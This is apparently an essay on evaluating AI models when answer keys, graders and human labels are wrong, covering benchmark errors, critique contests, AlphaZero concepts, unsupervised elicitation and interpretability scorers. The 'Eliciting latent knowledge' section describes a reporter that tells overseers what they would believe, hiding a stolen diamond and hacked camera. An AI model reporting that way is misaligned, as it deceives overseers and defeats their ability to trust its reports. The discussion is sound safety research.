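Suppose graders accept 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a model scores 73%. Its true accuracy is $(0.73-0.05)/(0.90-0.05) = 0.80$, so the score is seven points too low. With the same graders, a model that is right 10% of the time would score 13.5%, which is too high.

If graders make these errors at the same rates for two models, the gap between the models' scores is the true gap multiplied by $s-\alpha$. Here a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 8.5. When GPT-5.5 judged answers to questions with images, it accepted 84% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which would shrink the same gap to 4.4 points. The better model still scores higher as long as graders accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

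That changes if one model shares the key's mistakes. Perhaps the people who wrote the key relied on a textbook with errors in it, and model B learned from the same textbook:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 questions with a correct key | 810 | 765 |
| Right answers on the 100 questions with a wrong key | 90 | 35 |
| Answers that repeat the key's mistake | 0 | 60 |
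| True accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Score | 81% | 82.5% |

Model B scores higher even though model A is right far more often. Of model B's 200 wrong answers, 60 match the key, so $\alpha$ is 0.30 for model B and zero for model A. Applying the same correction to both models will leave them in the wrong order.

Estimating $s$ and $\alpha$ requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. Choi and colleagues point out that if fallible people labelled that set, the estimates describe agreement with those people, not correctness. Dawid and Skene's method can estimate graders' error rates without known answers, but not errors that all the graders share. Knowing a grader's overall accuracy isn't enough to make the correction. A grader that accepts every answer is 90% accurate on a model that is right 90% of the time, but its $s$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, so its grades contain no information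 about the model.

### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

Developers often make a test harder by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. This also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the answer key. Suppose they draft 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. They keep the 190 sound questions that it missed. If the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, they also keep all 50 faulty questions, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%.

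Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was built from questions that current models had failed to answer correctly. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), who built it, report more than 70,000 attempts to write such questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. About 13,000 succeeded and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. FutureHouse, a research organisation, later estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. If all of those answers were wrong, a perfect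 model would score about 71% on these subjects. The real ceiling may be higher, because some of the answers may be misleading without being wrong.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several AI models attempted the questions repeatedly, and a second group of experts decided what to accept. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For another 1,143, two teams independently proposed repairs and the second group of experts settled on a final version. Some of these repairs changed only the worked solution, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys. The remaining 689 questions stayed uncertain because the auditors lacked the expertise or evidence to resolve them.

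On text-only questions where the repairs changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 19% to 49%. This put GPT-5.2 ahead on these questions, although Gemini 3 Pro stayed ahead on the full set. The audit method may explain part of the rise. The auditors used the models' attempts to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so they would have been less likely to suspect a wrong answer key that the models happened to match.

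Some of the corrections are also debatable. In one technique, a model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. One question was what fraction of the drafted tokens the second model would accept if the two models were identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on a chip can round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer familiar with real systems could still defend the original.

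*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, November 2026) measured how strongly this kind of selection concentrates label errors. Guo ran 66 classifiers on 50,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Two research groups had already had people relabel these photos, and by the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 photos that every classifier failed on, 61% of the labels were wrong. Only 11% of these photos showed a single, correctly labelled object that the classifiers had failed to recognise, which is what a developer would hope to find. By the older relabelling, the share of wrong labels rose from 15.7% of all the photos to 69% of those that every classifier failed on. The two relabellings disagree about 14% of the photos, so neither is a perfect standard, but both show the same pattern.

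Checking the photos where every classifier disagrees with the label is therefore an efficient way to find labelling errors, but it misses most of them. About 5,400 photos in the full set were wrongly labelled, and every classifier disagreed with the label on only about 1,100 of these. On the other four-fifths, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label.

### When the automatic judge is wrong

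Even a correct key doesn't help if the grader can't tell that an answer matches it. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, studied this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 maths problems at the level of international competitions. In their revised version, Omni-MATH-2, they edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for grading against an exact answer. Some of the tagged problems had lost a diagram. GPT-5 correctly replied to 28 of these that it didn't have enough information. Of the two automatic judges, one marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong.

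The researchers then graded five models on the 4,181 untagged problems twice, once with Omni-Judge, which came with the original test, and once with the newer GPT-5 mini. Switching to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. In 14 cases, the problem or its answer key was faulty. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

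This figure covers only answers on which the judges disagreed, so it isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The judges agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers, and the mathematicians did not examine those, so any mistakes the judges shared went undetected. GPT-5's total score was nearly the same with either judge, so Omni-Judge's errors must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out, though they did not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2.

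One of the faulty answer keys is for a problem that asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1) and the same pairs reversed. But (9, 2) also works, because $9^2+2^2 = 85$, $9\times 2-1 = 17$, and $85 = 5 \times 17$. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every such pair. GPT-5 mini marked that answer wrong because it was told to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge marked it right, though for bad reasons.

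### Settling a dispute fairly

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, the reviewer shouldn't know which answer came from which. Otherwise she may favor one because she trusts the model or the colleague who wrote the key. She can see the two answers in random order and decide that one is right, both are, neither is, or the question has no single answer.

She also needs evidence that doesn't come from either side, such as a biopsy, a published measurement or a calculation she can repeat. If she uses AI models for help, the model in dispute shouldn't be one of them. The mathematicians in Ballon and colleagues' study checked one of GPT-5's answers with help from a group of models that included GPT-5. This probably did little harm because they could check the proof themselves, but it would be a serious problem for a question about history or medicine.

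Reviewers make mistakes too, so an audit should include some items with known answers. Guo did this for ImageNet-Hard, a test built from images that a classifier had failed. About half of its images had no independent relabelling. One annotator, who saw no model outputs, examined 200 of those and reached a decision on 143. Of these, 41% had a wrong label. On the items with known answers, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and never called a correct label wrong. If the annotator finds only 10 in 14 wrong labels, the true share is about $0.41/(10/14)$, or 57%. This estimate is very uncertain (40% to 90%) because there were so few known items, and a second annotator would have helped.

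Guo also used two AI judges. On the ImageNet-Hard images, they found 65% of the wrong labels that the same annotator found. On another test, ImageNet-A, they found only one of 14. A judge's error rate on one set of images may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on another.

The mistake that most favours the model is to re-examine only the answers that the key marked wrong. Model B in the earlier table had 175 such answers. A perfect reviewer would find that 35 of them were right, and its score would rise from 82.5% to 86%. But its true accuracy is 80%. The reviewer never looked at the 60 wrong answers that matched the key, so they still count as right. In terms of the correction formula, checking the failures raises $s$ to 1 and leaves $\alpha$ alone, so the new score is

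$$\theta + \alpha(1-\theta) = 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.86.$$

Such an audit can never lower a score, and even with a perfect reviewer the result can't fall below the model's true accuracy.

On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, Guo accepted the corrected labels *in addition to* the original ones, which is equivalent to checking only the model's failures. This raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted *only* the corrected labels on images that had them, the gain was 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Of the model's original errors, 26% were now counted as correct, but 13% of its original successes were now counted as wrong because it had named an object that wasn't in the picture. The model had many more original successes than errors, so the two changes nearly cancelled.

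An audit therefore has to cover agreements as well. There are usually too many to check individually, but a random sample gives an estimate. Model B matched the key 825 times. If a reviewer checks a random fifth of those matches, or 165, and finds 12 wrong answers, she can estimate about 60 in total. The plausible range is roughly 30 to 90, so a more precise correction would need a larger sample.

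She can also divide the answers into groups, for example by how confident the model was, and sample from each. This estimates the score fairly only if she weights each group by its size. Choi and colleagues tested this by simulation with GPT-5.5, whose answers were mostly in the high-confidence groups. With 200 checks, sampling every group equally gave a typical error of 4.6 points, while sampling in proportion to size gave 2.5. The model may well be confident in a mistake it learned from the same textbook as the people who wrote the answer key, so concentrating on answers it was unsure about could miss such mistakes.

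### Correct until someone finds an error

These audits require someone who can establish the right answer. For a fifty-page proof, that may take more time than anyone has, but checking one alleged mistake might take minutes. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) base a standard on this difference in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They call an answer critique-resilient if it survives attempts to show that it is wrong.

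The definition depends on a "witness", something that proves an error and that a person can check by reading only a short part of the answer. It could be a counterexample, a false step in the algebra or a test that a program fails. The pair (9, 2) is a witness against the Omni-MATH key, and a reader can check it without knowing how to solve the problem. A critique is a claim that something is wrong, together with a witness. A verifier with limited time then upholds the critique, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. An answer is critique-resilient, for a particular set of critics, verifier and time limit, if the verifier upholds none of the critics' critiques, either for an error or for leaving out steps needed to check the answer.

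Marro and colleagues turned this into a contest between models:

1. One model writes a maths question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for a fault in the question or the answer. A single upheld critique removes the question.
3. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or criticises it, and the two may then debate the criticism for up to five turns each.
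5. The remaining models vote on the criticism. If they aren't unanimous, people decide.

In the fourth step, a critique can also claim that the question itself is ambiguous or contradictory. If the verifier upholds it, neither model wins. The results then go into a version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model $b$ successfully answers question $i$ by model $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_b-\gamma_a-\delta_{ai})}}.$$

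Here $\beta_b$ is how good $b$ is at answering, $\gamma_a$ is how hard $a$'s questions tend to be for others, and $\delta_{ai}$ is the extra difficulty of this question. Nobody has to supply an answer key or decide in advance which questions are hard.

The researchers ran the contest with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 branches of mathematics. This produced 352 questions and 2,464 attempts to answer them, and took about 90 hours of work by people with advanced degrees. The ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results on three maths competitions. This supports the ranking only modestly, because the models differed so much in ability that almost any reasonable maths test would have put GPT-3.5 near the bottom.

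Replacing the human adjudicators with a model is a more interesting test, because people may one day be much weaker at mathematics than the models they grade. The ranking hardly changed even when GPT-3.5 made the decisions (a correlation of at least 0.98). Although GPT-3.5 was by far the worst at answering the questions, it could apparently judge a specific criticism well enough.

An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. If two surviving answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for such contradictions, and it found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. The low rate for strong models is encouraging, but two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so this check can miss errors that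 models share, and the critics might miss them too. The standard can also be too strict, since a correct answer loses if its explanation leaves out too much to be checked.

The method works only where errors have short proofs, which are common in mathematics and programming but much less so elsewhere. One example question from Humanity's Last Exam is how many pairs of tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. If a model answers with the wrong number, nothing in its answer exposes the mistake, so someone has to consult an anatomist or examine a hummingbird. For a comment like "Nice try, grandpa", there may be no error to prove. Marro and colleagues caution against using the method where errors lack short proofs, and leave open whether it could work for ethics, creative writing or policy.

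If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step without critics or an answer key, and nobody has to follow the whole argument. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. Marro and colleagues note that formal checking gives strong guarantees where it applies, but doesn't cover tasks that people have specified only informally or in part.

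## Explaining what a model has learned that annotators cannot label

An anatomist could settle a dispute about a hummingbird's tendons, but models also learn things that no expert can label, because people can't see them when they look at the same item.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a large health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. On both sets, the networks told men from women with an AUC of 0.97, which means they would give a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman 97% of the time. Their age estimates for the UK Biobank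 patients were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age every time.

Researchers had not previously thought that these photographs contained such information in a measurable form, so asking eye doctors to label them would have been pointless. Poplin and colleagues used the sex in each patient's record instead. Somebody wrote that down too, but not by looking at the retina. (Records play the same part in the latent-knowledge tests of natural language autoencoders.)

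The records show that the networks' predictions are right, but not how the networks make them. To investigate this, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that mattered to each prediction. Ophthalmologists who didn't know what the networks were predicting then described the highlighted regions in 100 images. When the prediction was of sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

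This explains little. The heat maps came from separate, smaller and less accurate networks, which may not use the same cues as the networks that scored 0.97. Even if the optic disc is the right place to look, a doctor who knows this still can't tell a man's disc from a woman's. A better explanation would name a difference she could look for. Researchers could then test it by asking her to sort new photographs by sex and checking her answers against the patients' records.

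### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, ran a test of this kind in chess. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. The researchers looked for concepts that it uses and people don't:

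1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered.
2. They searched for a direction $v$ in the activations that separates the two, so that $v^\top z_t^{+} > v^\top z_t^{-}$ at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation in the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation in the worse one. They preferred directions with few non-zero entries. Each direction is a candidate concept.
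3. They checked whether another program could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

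Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
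| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and then moved it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

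Success here meant that the pupils improved, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. So the experiment tests simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output after seeing an explanation, with AlphaZero's solutions as the explanation. Predicting AlphaZero better also means playing better chess, but only because AlphaZero is so strong.

The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is weaker. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the solutions may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. No grandmaster studied a comparison set of AlphaZero positions that had no concept in common. The program students did, and they learned less from random positions than from positions that shared a concept. But studying positions that shared a concept also improved their play on random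 positions more than studying random positions did, so some of the benefit may have come from those positions being better training material in general.

### A reporter that gives the answer people would believe

These researchers could check their results against patients' records and AlphaZero's strength. Often no such check is available, and the obvious alternative is to train the model to report what it has learned, using human labels as the correct answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why this could fail.

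"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the AI chooses plans whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some plans might produce a good picture because someone has hacked the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor must represent this tampering. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on answers from annotators who have seen the video and the plan.

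Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what an annotator would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

| What happens | Annotator | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief openly carries it out | no | no | no |
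| A thief takes it and hacks the camera clumsily | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera undetectably | yes | no | yes |

Suppose $h(x)$ is the annotator's answer in situation $x$, and $t(x)$ is the answer that follows from the predictor's information. Training penalises a reporter whenever its answer differs from $h(x)$. A perfect human simulator outputs $h(x)$ and is never penalised, whereas the direct translator outputs $t(x)$ and is penalised whenever $t(x) \neq h(x)$.

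If the developers train only on situations that people can judge correctly, and the predictor also gets them right, then $t(x) = h(x)$ and both reporters score 100%, however many such situations there are. Only situations where $t(x)$ and $h(x)$ differ can separate the reporters, and in those the label matches the simulator's answer. If 10 labels in 1,000 are wrong because nobody noticed the hacking, the direct translator scores 99% and the simulator scores 100%. Errors in a test's answer key can reverse the ranking of two models in the same way, but here they also affect which reporter training produces.

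The labels could come from someone better informed, such as a person who operates the vault, plans a trick that would fool other people, and then labels the result. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would fail only when the AI found a trick based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that people could, at a reasonable cost, learn everything the predictor had learned.

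The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that uses pairs of situations. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. A pure human simulator has to give the same answers in both, because an observer would see no difference, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But a reporter's answers could differ for some reason unrelated to the diamond, so a difference doesn't prove that the reporter is honest.

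This argument is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that ordinary training would produce a direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on and translating that may be the easiest way to answer. But they argue that developers can't tell from the score on checkable questions which reporter they have. Annotators' grades have the same limit when a comment model learns to explain its own flags.

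### Getting the model to label its own data

If human labels can teach a model to imitate annotators, one response is to train without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a language model labels the data and then trains on its own labels. It looks for a set of labels that fit together. If $D$ is a set of items $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, its score is

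$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others. $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both being labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

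1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. Pick another item, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the items involved and keep the best.
4. Compare the new score with the old one. Keep the change if the score went up. If it went down, usually undo the change, and do so more strictly as the search goes on.
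5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the model on the finished labels.

For example, take the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Consistency requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. When the honesty claim is marked true, the model assigns a high probability to the claim about correct code being true as well, so labelling both claims true gets a high score. Labelling both false is also consistent, and scores lower only because it doesn't fit what the model has already learned about the word "harmless".

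Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with the ones that came with each dataset, using Llama models:

| Task | Source of the dataset's labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | answer key | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
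| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | one annotator per item | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | the bloggers themselves | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The blog task most resembles the retinal study, because people are bad at it and the correct answers come from the bloggers' own reports. Five annotators were right only about 60% of the time. The model did about as well with ICM, which gave it no examples of correct answers, as it did when it had such examples.

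On Alpaca, the test answers were majority votes among four people, so ICM's gain means that it predicted the majority view better than a model trained on single, noisier labels did. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model had learned to identify the more helpful reply more accurately than people can.

ICM can only bring out a concept that the model already finds natural. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they used ICM to label which poem was better, its labels were no more accurate than guessing.

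They also used the method to train a chatbot. An early version of Claude 4 Sonnet, before any training as an assistant, labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's high-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant. On average, the two assistants did equally well. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

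People's judgements were still involved in this result. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants, and its training presumably drew on human preferences. People also chose the words "helpful, harmless and honest". When Wen and colleagues tested the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. It reached 66% on two difficult sets of questions where most of the reward models were close to chance.

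### Coherent labels about the wrong thing

Concepts other than truth can also produce a coherent set of labels. For example, labels for whether a statement sounds left-wing are predictable from one another and needn't contradict each other. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tests what happens when such a concept competes with the one the developers want.

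They tested a method similar to ICM that takes less compute, but not ICM itself. In this method, a model labels some examples, the next prompt includes those examples with the model's labels, and the process repeats. Earlier work had found that the resulting labels are about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested several methods that look for a "truth" direction in the activations, some with no labels and some with labels from an easier task.

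One experiment used maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. Whether somebody agrees with a solution is apparently a more prominent feature for the model than the solution's punctuation.

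In another experiment, models labelled political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. The exception was the method related to ICM that needs less compute. Its labels matched explicitness better than toxicity, but on the political statements they matched leaning better than accuracy.

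Two other conditions caused trouble. Real data may contain very few examples of what developers want to find, such as malicious commands among thousands of safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them ranked malicious commands above safe ones more than 75% of the time. A method trained on a separate, easier task with labels did so 87% of the time with the larger of two Llama models. Some questions also have no correct answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the values as to the maths.

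These experiments used fairly small models and did not include fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues used for some of their best results, so ICM might do better. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A human simulator's answers are also consistent and predictable from one another, because "what people would believe" is a coherent concept that language models have plenty of opportunity to learn. Leaving out the human labels removes the direct reward for imitating annotators, but the search can still settle on their beliefs.

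Developers can rule out some wrong concepts by checking cases where they know the answer and the wrong concept would give a different one. For example, false left-wing statements and true right-wing ones would show whether the labels track politics. This check can't separate truth from human belief, because developers would need cases where people believe something false and someone knows it is false. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method can fail unnoticed when there are no such cases.

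### Concepts without a word

The questions so far have used existing words, such as "male", "true" and "harmless", but a model may have learned something that no existing word describes. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue for inventing new words to help them communicate. Some words would name machine concepts that people need to learn, and others would give models a precise version of a human concept. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to carry precise information. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

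The chess study shows why ordinary words might not be enough. Schut and colleagues described the concept behind the bishop move as plans that exploit an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive purposes, which would fit a lot of good chess. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common, and suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

The evidence on how foreign these concepts are is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy,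 but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may use different concepts, or they may encode the familiar ones in a form harder to read. Either way, finding some human concepts in a network doesn't show that they are enough to explain its moves.

The obvious objection to new words is that they explain nothing to people who can't use them. If a researcher labels a feature "blorf" but can't say when it is active, the label identifies the feature without explaining it. The two demonstrations don't fully answer this objection. They show that a model can respond to a new word as intended, but the words were for length and variety, which people already understood. It is harder to teach people a word for something they don't yet understand.

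The reply is right about what an explanation has to achieve, but it doesn't rule out new words. People learn many words from examples before they can define them, and the grandmasters apparently learned something from examples without a word for it. So researchers can test a new word by checking whether people who have learned it can apply it to new cases. For the invented "insults" feature, they could show moderators twenty comments that activate it and twenty that don't, call the first group "blorf", and ask them to sort forty more. They would then check the moderators' answers against the model's activations. If moderators sort the comments well, the word is useful to them, even if they can't define it. They might then notice that "words common in abusive comments" describes the first group just as well, and no longer need the new word.

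New words help less when someone wants an answer to a question they already had. Christiano and colleagues consider the possibility that the model that best predicts what the vault's camera will show has no part that corresponds to "diamond". People could invent names for its parts and learn to use them correctly, but somebody would still have to work out what those parts imply about whether the diamond had been stolen, which is what its owner wants to know.

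## Whether any test avoids human judgement

A test of whether moderators can use the word "blorf" compares their answers with the model's activations, so nobody has to label the comments. But to run such a test on thousands of features, researchers replace the moderators with a language model, and they usually justify this by showing that its answers agree with people's. The test then still relies on human judgements, and if those are a poor standard for explanations, it is hard to see why agreeing with them would make the language model a good scorer.

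This is a regress argument. Each standard needs something else to show that it is sound, and the chain seems to end with a person's judgement every time:

- Agreement with annotators uses human labels from the start.
- Prediction of activations compares guesses with measured numbers, but the scorer has to understand the description as its readers do.
- Simulatability compares predictions with the model's real outputs, but someone has to choose the observers and the test inputs.
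- Intervention measures a change in the output, but a person decides what change "insults" implies.
- Reconstruction error needs no judge, but a low error doesn't show that the text means what a reader takes it to mean.
- Planted answers are certain, but someone has to judge whether the unplanted case is similar enough.

Human judgement does return, but how much this matters depends on what people are judging. English speakers can reliably judge whether "You're an idiot" fits the word "insult", but not how a model processes the sentence. A scorer that agrees with them about whether text fits a word has therefore learned something useful. (A short program can check a description like "active on these forty words" without relying on their judgement.) The regress is a more serious problem when researchers validate a scorer by asking people whether an explanation is good.

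### Checking a scorer against people

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way of training SAEs that discourages them from splitting one concept among several features. To score each feature, one language model described it from 15 texts, and GPT-5-mini used the description to predict whether the feature was active in each of 15 new texts. Three annotators then did both jobs for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. But the scores based on their predictions had a correlation of only 0.74 with those based on GPT-5-mini's, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators.

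The match rate is high partly because most of the predictions are easy. In one example from the paper, the description is about round shapes, and nine of the 15 texts have nothing to do with them. The correlation depends on how much the scores differ between features, and the scores probably didn't differ much. Most of the SAEs in the study averaged about 0.92, or roughly one mistake in 15 texts.

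Suppose an annotator and GPT-5-mini disagree on 12 of the 450 predictions, each about a different feature. Exactly one of them is right each time, so their scores for that feature differ by one text. If the disagreements favour each side equally, and both sets of scores have the same variance $V$ (counting right answers per feature), the correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{12/30}{2V}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.88 right answers, $r$ is 0.74. With a standard deviation of 3, the same 12 disagreements would give 0.98.

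GPT-5-mini therefore seems a fair substitute for these annotators for averaging scores over many features, but a worse one for ranking individual features. Small differences between averages are also unreliable. The new SAEs averaged 0.924 and the most similar ordinary ones 0.921, a gap far smaller than the 2.7% of predictions on which people and GPT-5-mini disagreed. In their results, Jin and colleagues say that the method does not significantly affect interpretability, which fits these scores, but in their abstract they say that it "enhances latent interpretability", which these scores don't show. Agreement with people also doesn't show that a scorer used the explanation, since cues in the test items can reveal the answers.

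In that study, the activations showed who was right. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had no such check and validated its scorer against human ratings. The paper's system describes how a feature connects its inputs to its effects. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats and make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The scorer, a language model, rates each description from 1 to 5. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 features without seeing the model's scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's, and they agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions on 38 and 37 of the features.

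This shows that the scorer judges much as these two researchers do. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are true, because people and language models may both favour a neat description, such as one about cats and cuteness. A second language model judged a larger set of features from the same evidence as the first, and agreed with it on only 80.4% of the pass-or-fail decisions.

### Experts without an answer key

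Kim and colleagues' tool DECODE relies on expert judgement. Three experts each spent about two hours using it to sort 16,384 features of a Gemma model into five categories, including "well explained" and "noisy" (the texts activating the feature had no coherent pattern). Each expert categorised 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those decisions to the rest.

Kim and colleagues needed a reference standard to assess how well experts had checked language models' descriptions, and they could get one only through more judgement. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The author then consulted Claude's reasons before choosing the final labels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these labels reflect the author's interpretation of the categories and are not independent ground truth.

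| Labels compared with the reference | F1, averaged over the categories |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, hand-labelled features only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Combining experts raises the score a lot, mostly because it avoids the classifier. At least one expert had labelled each of the 233 features by hand, and the combined score is about the same as each expert's score on hand-labelled features alone.

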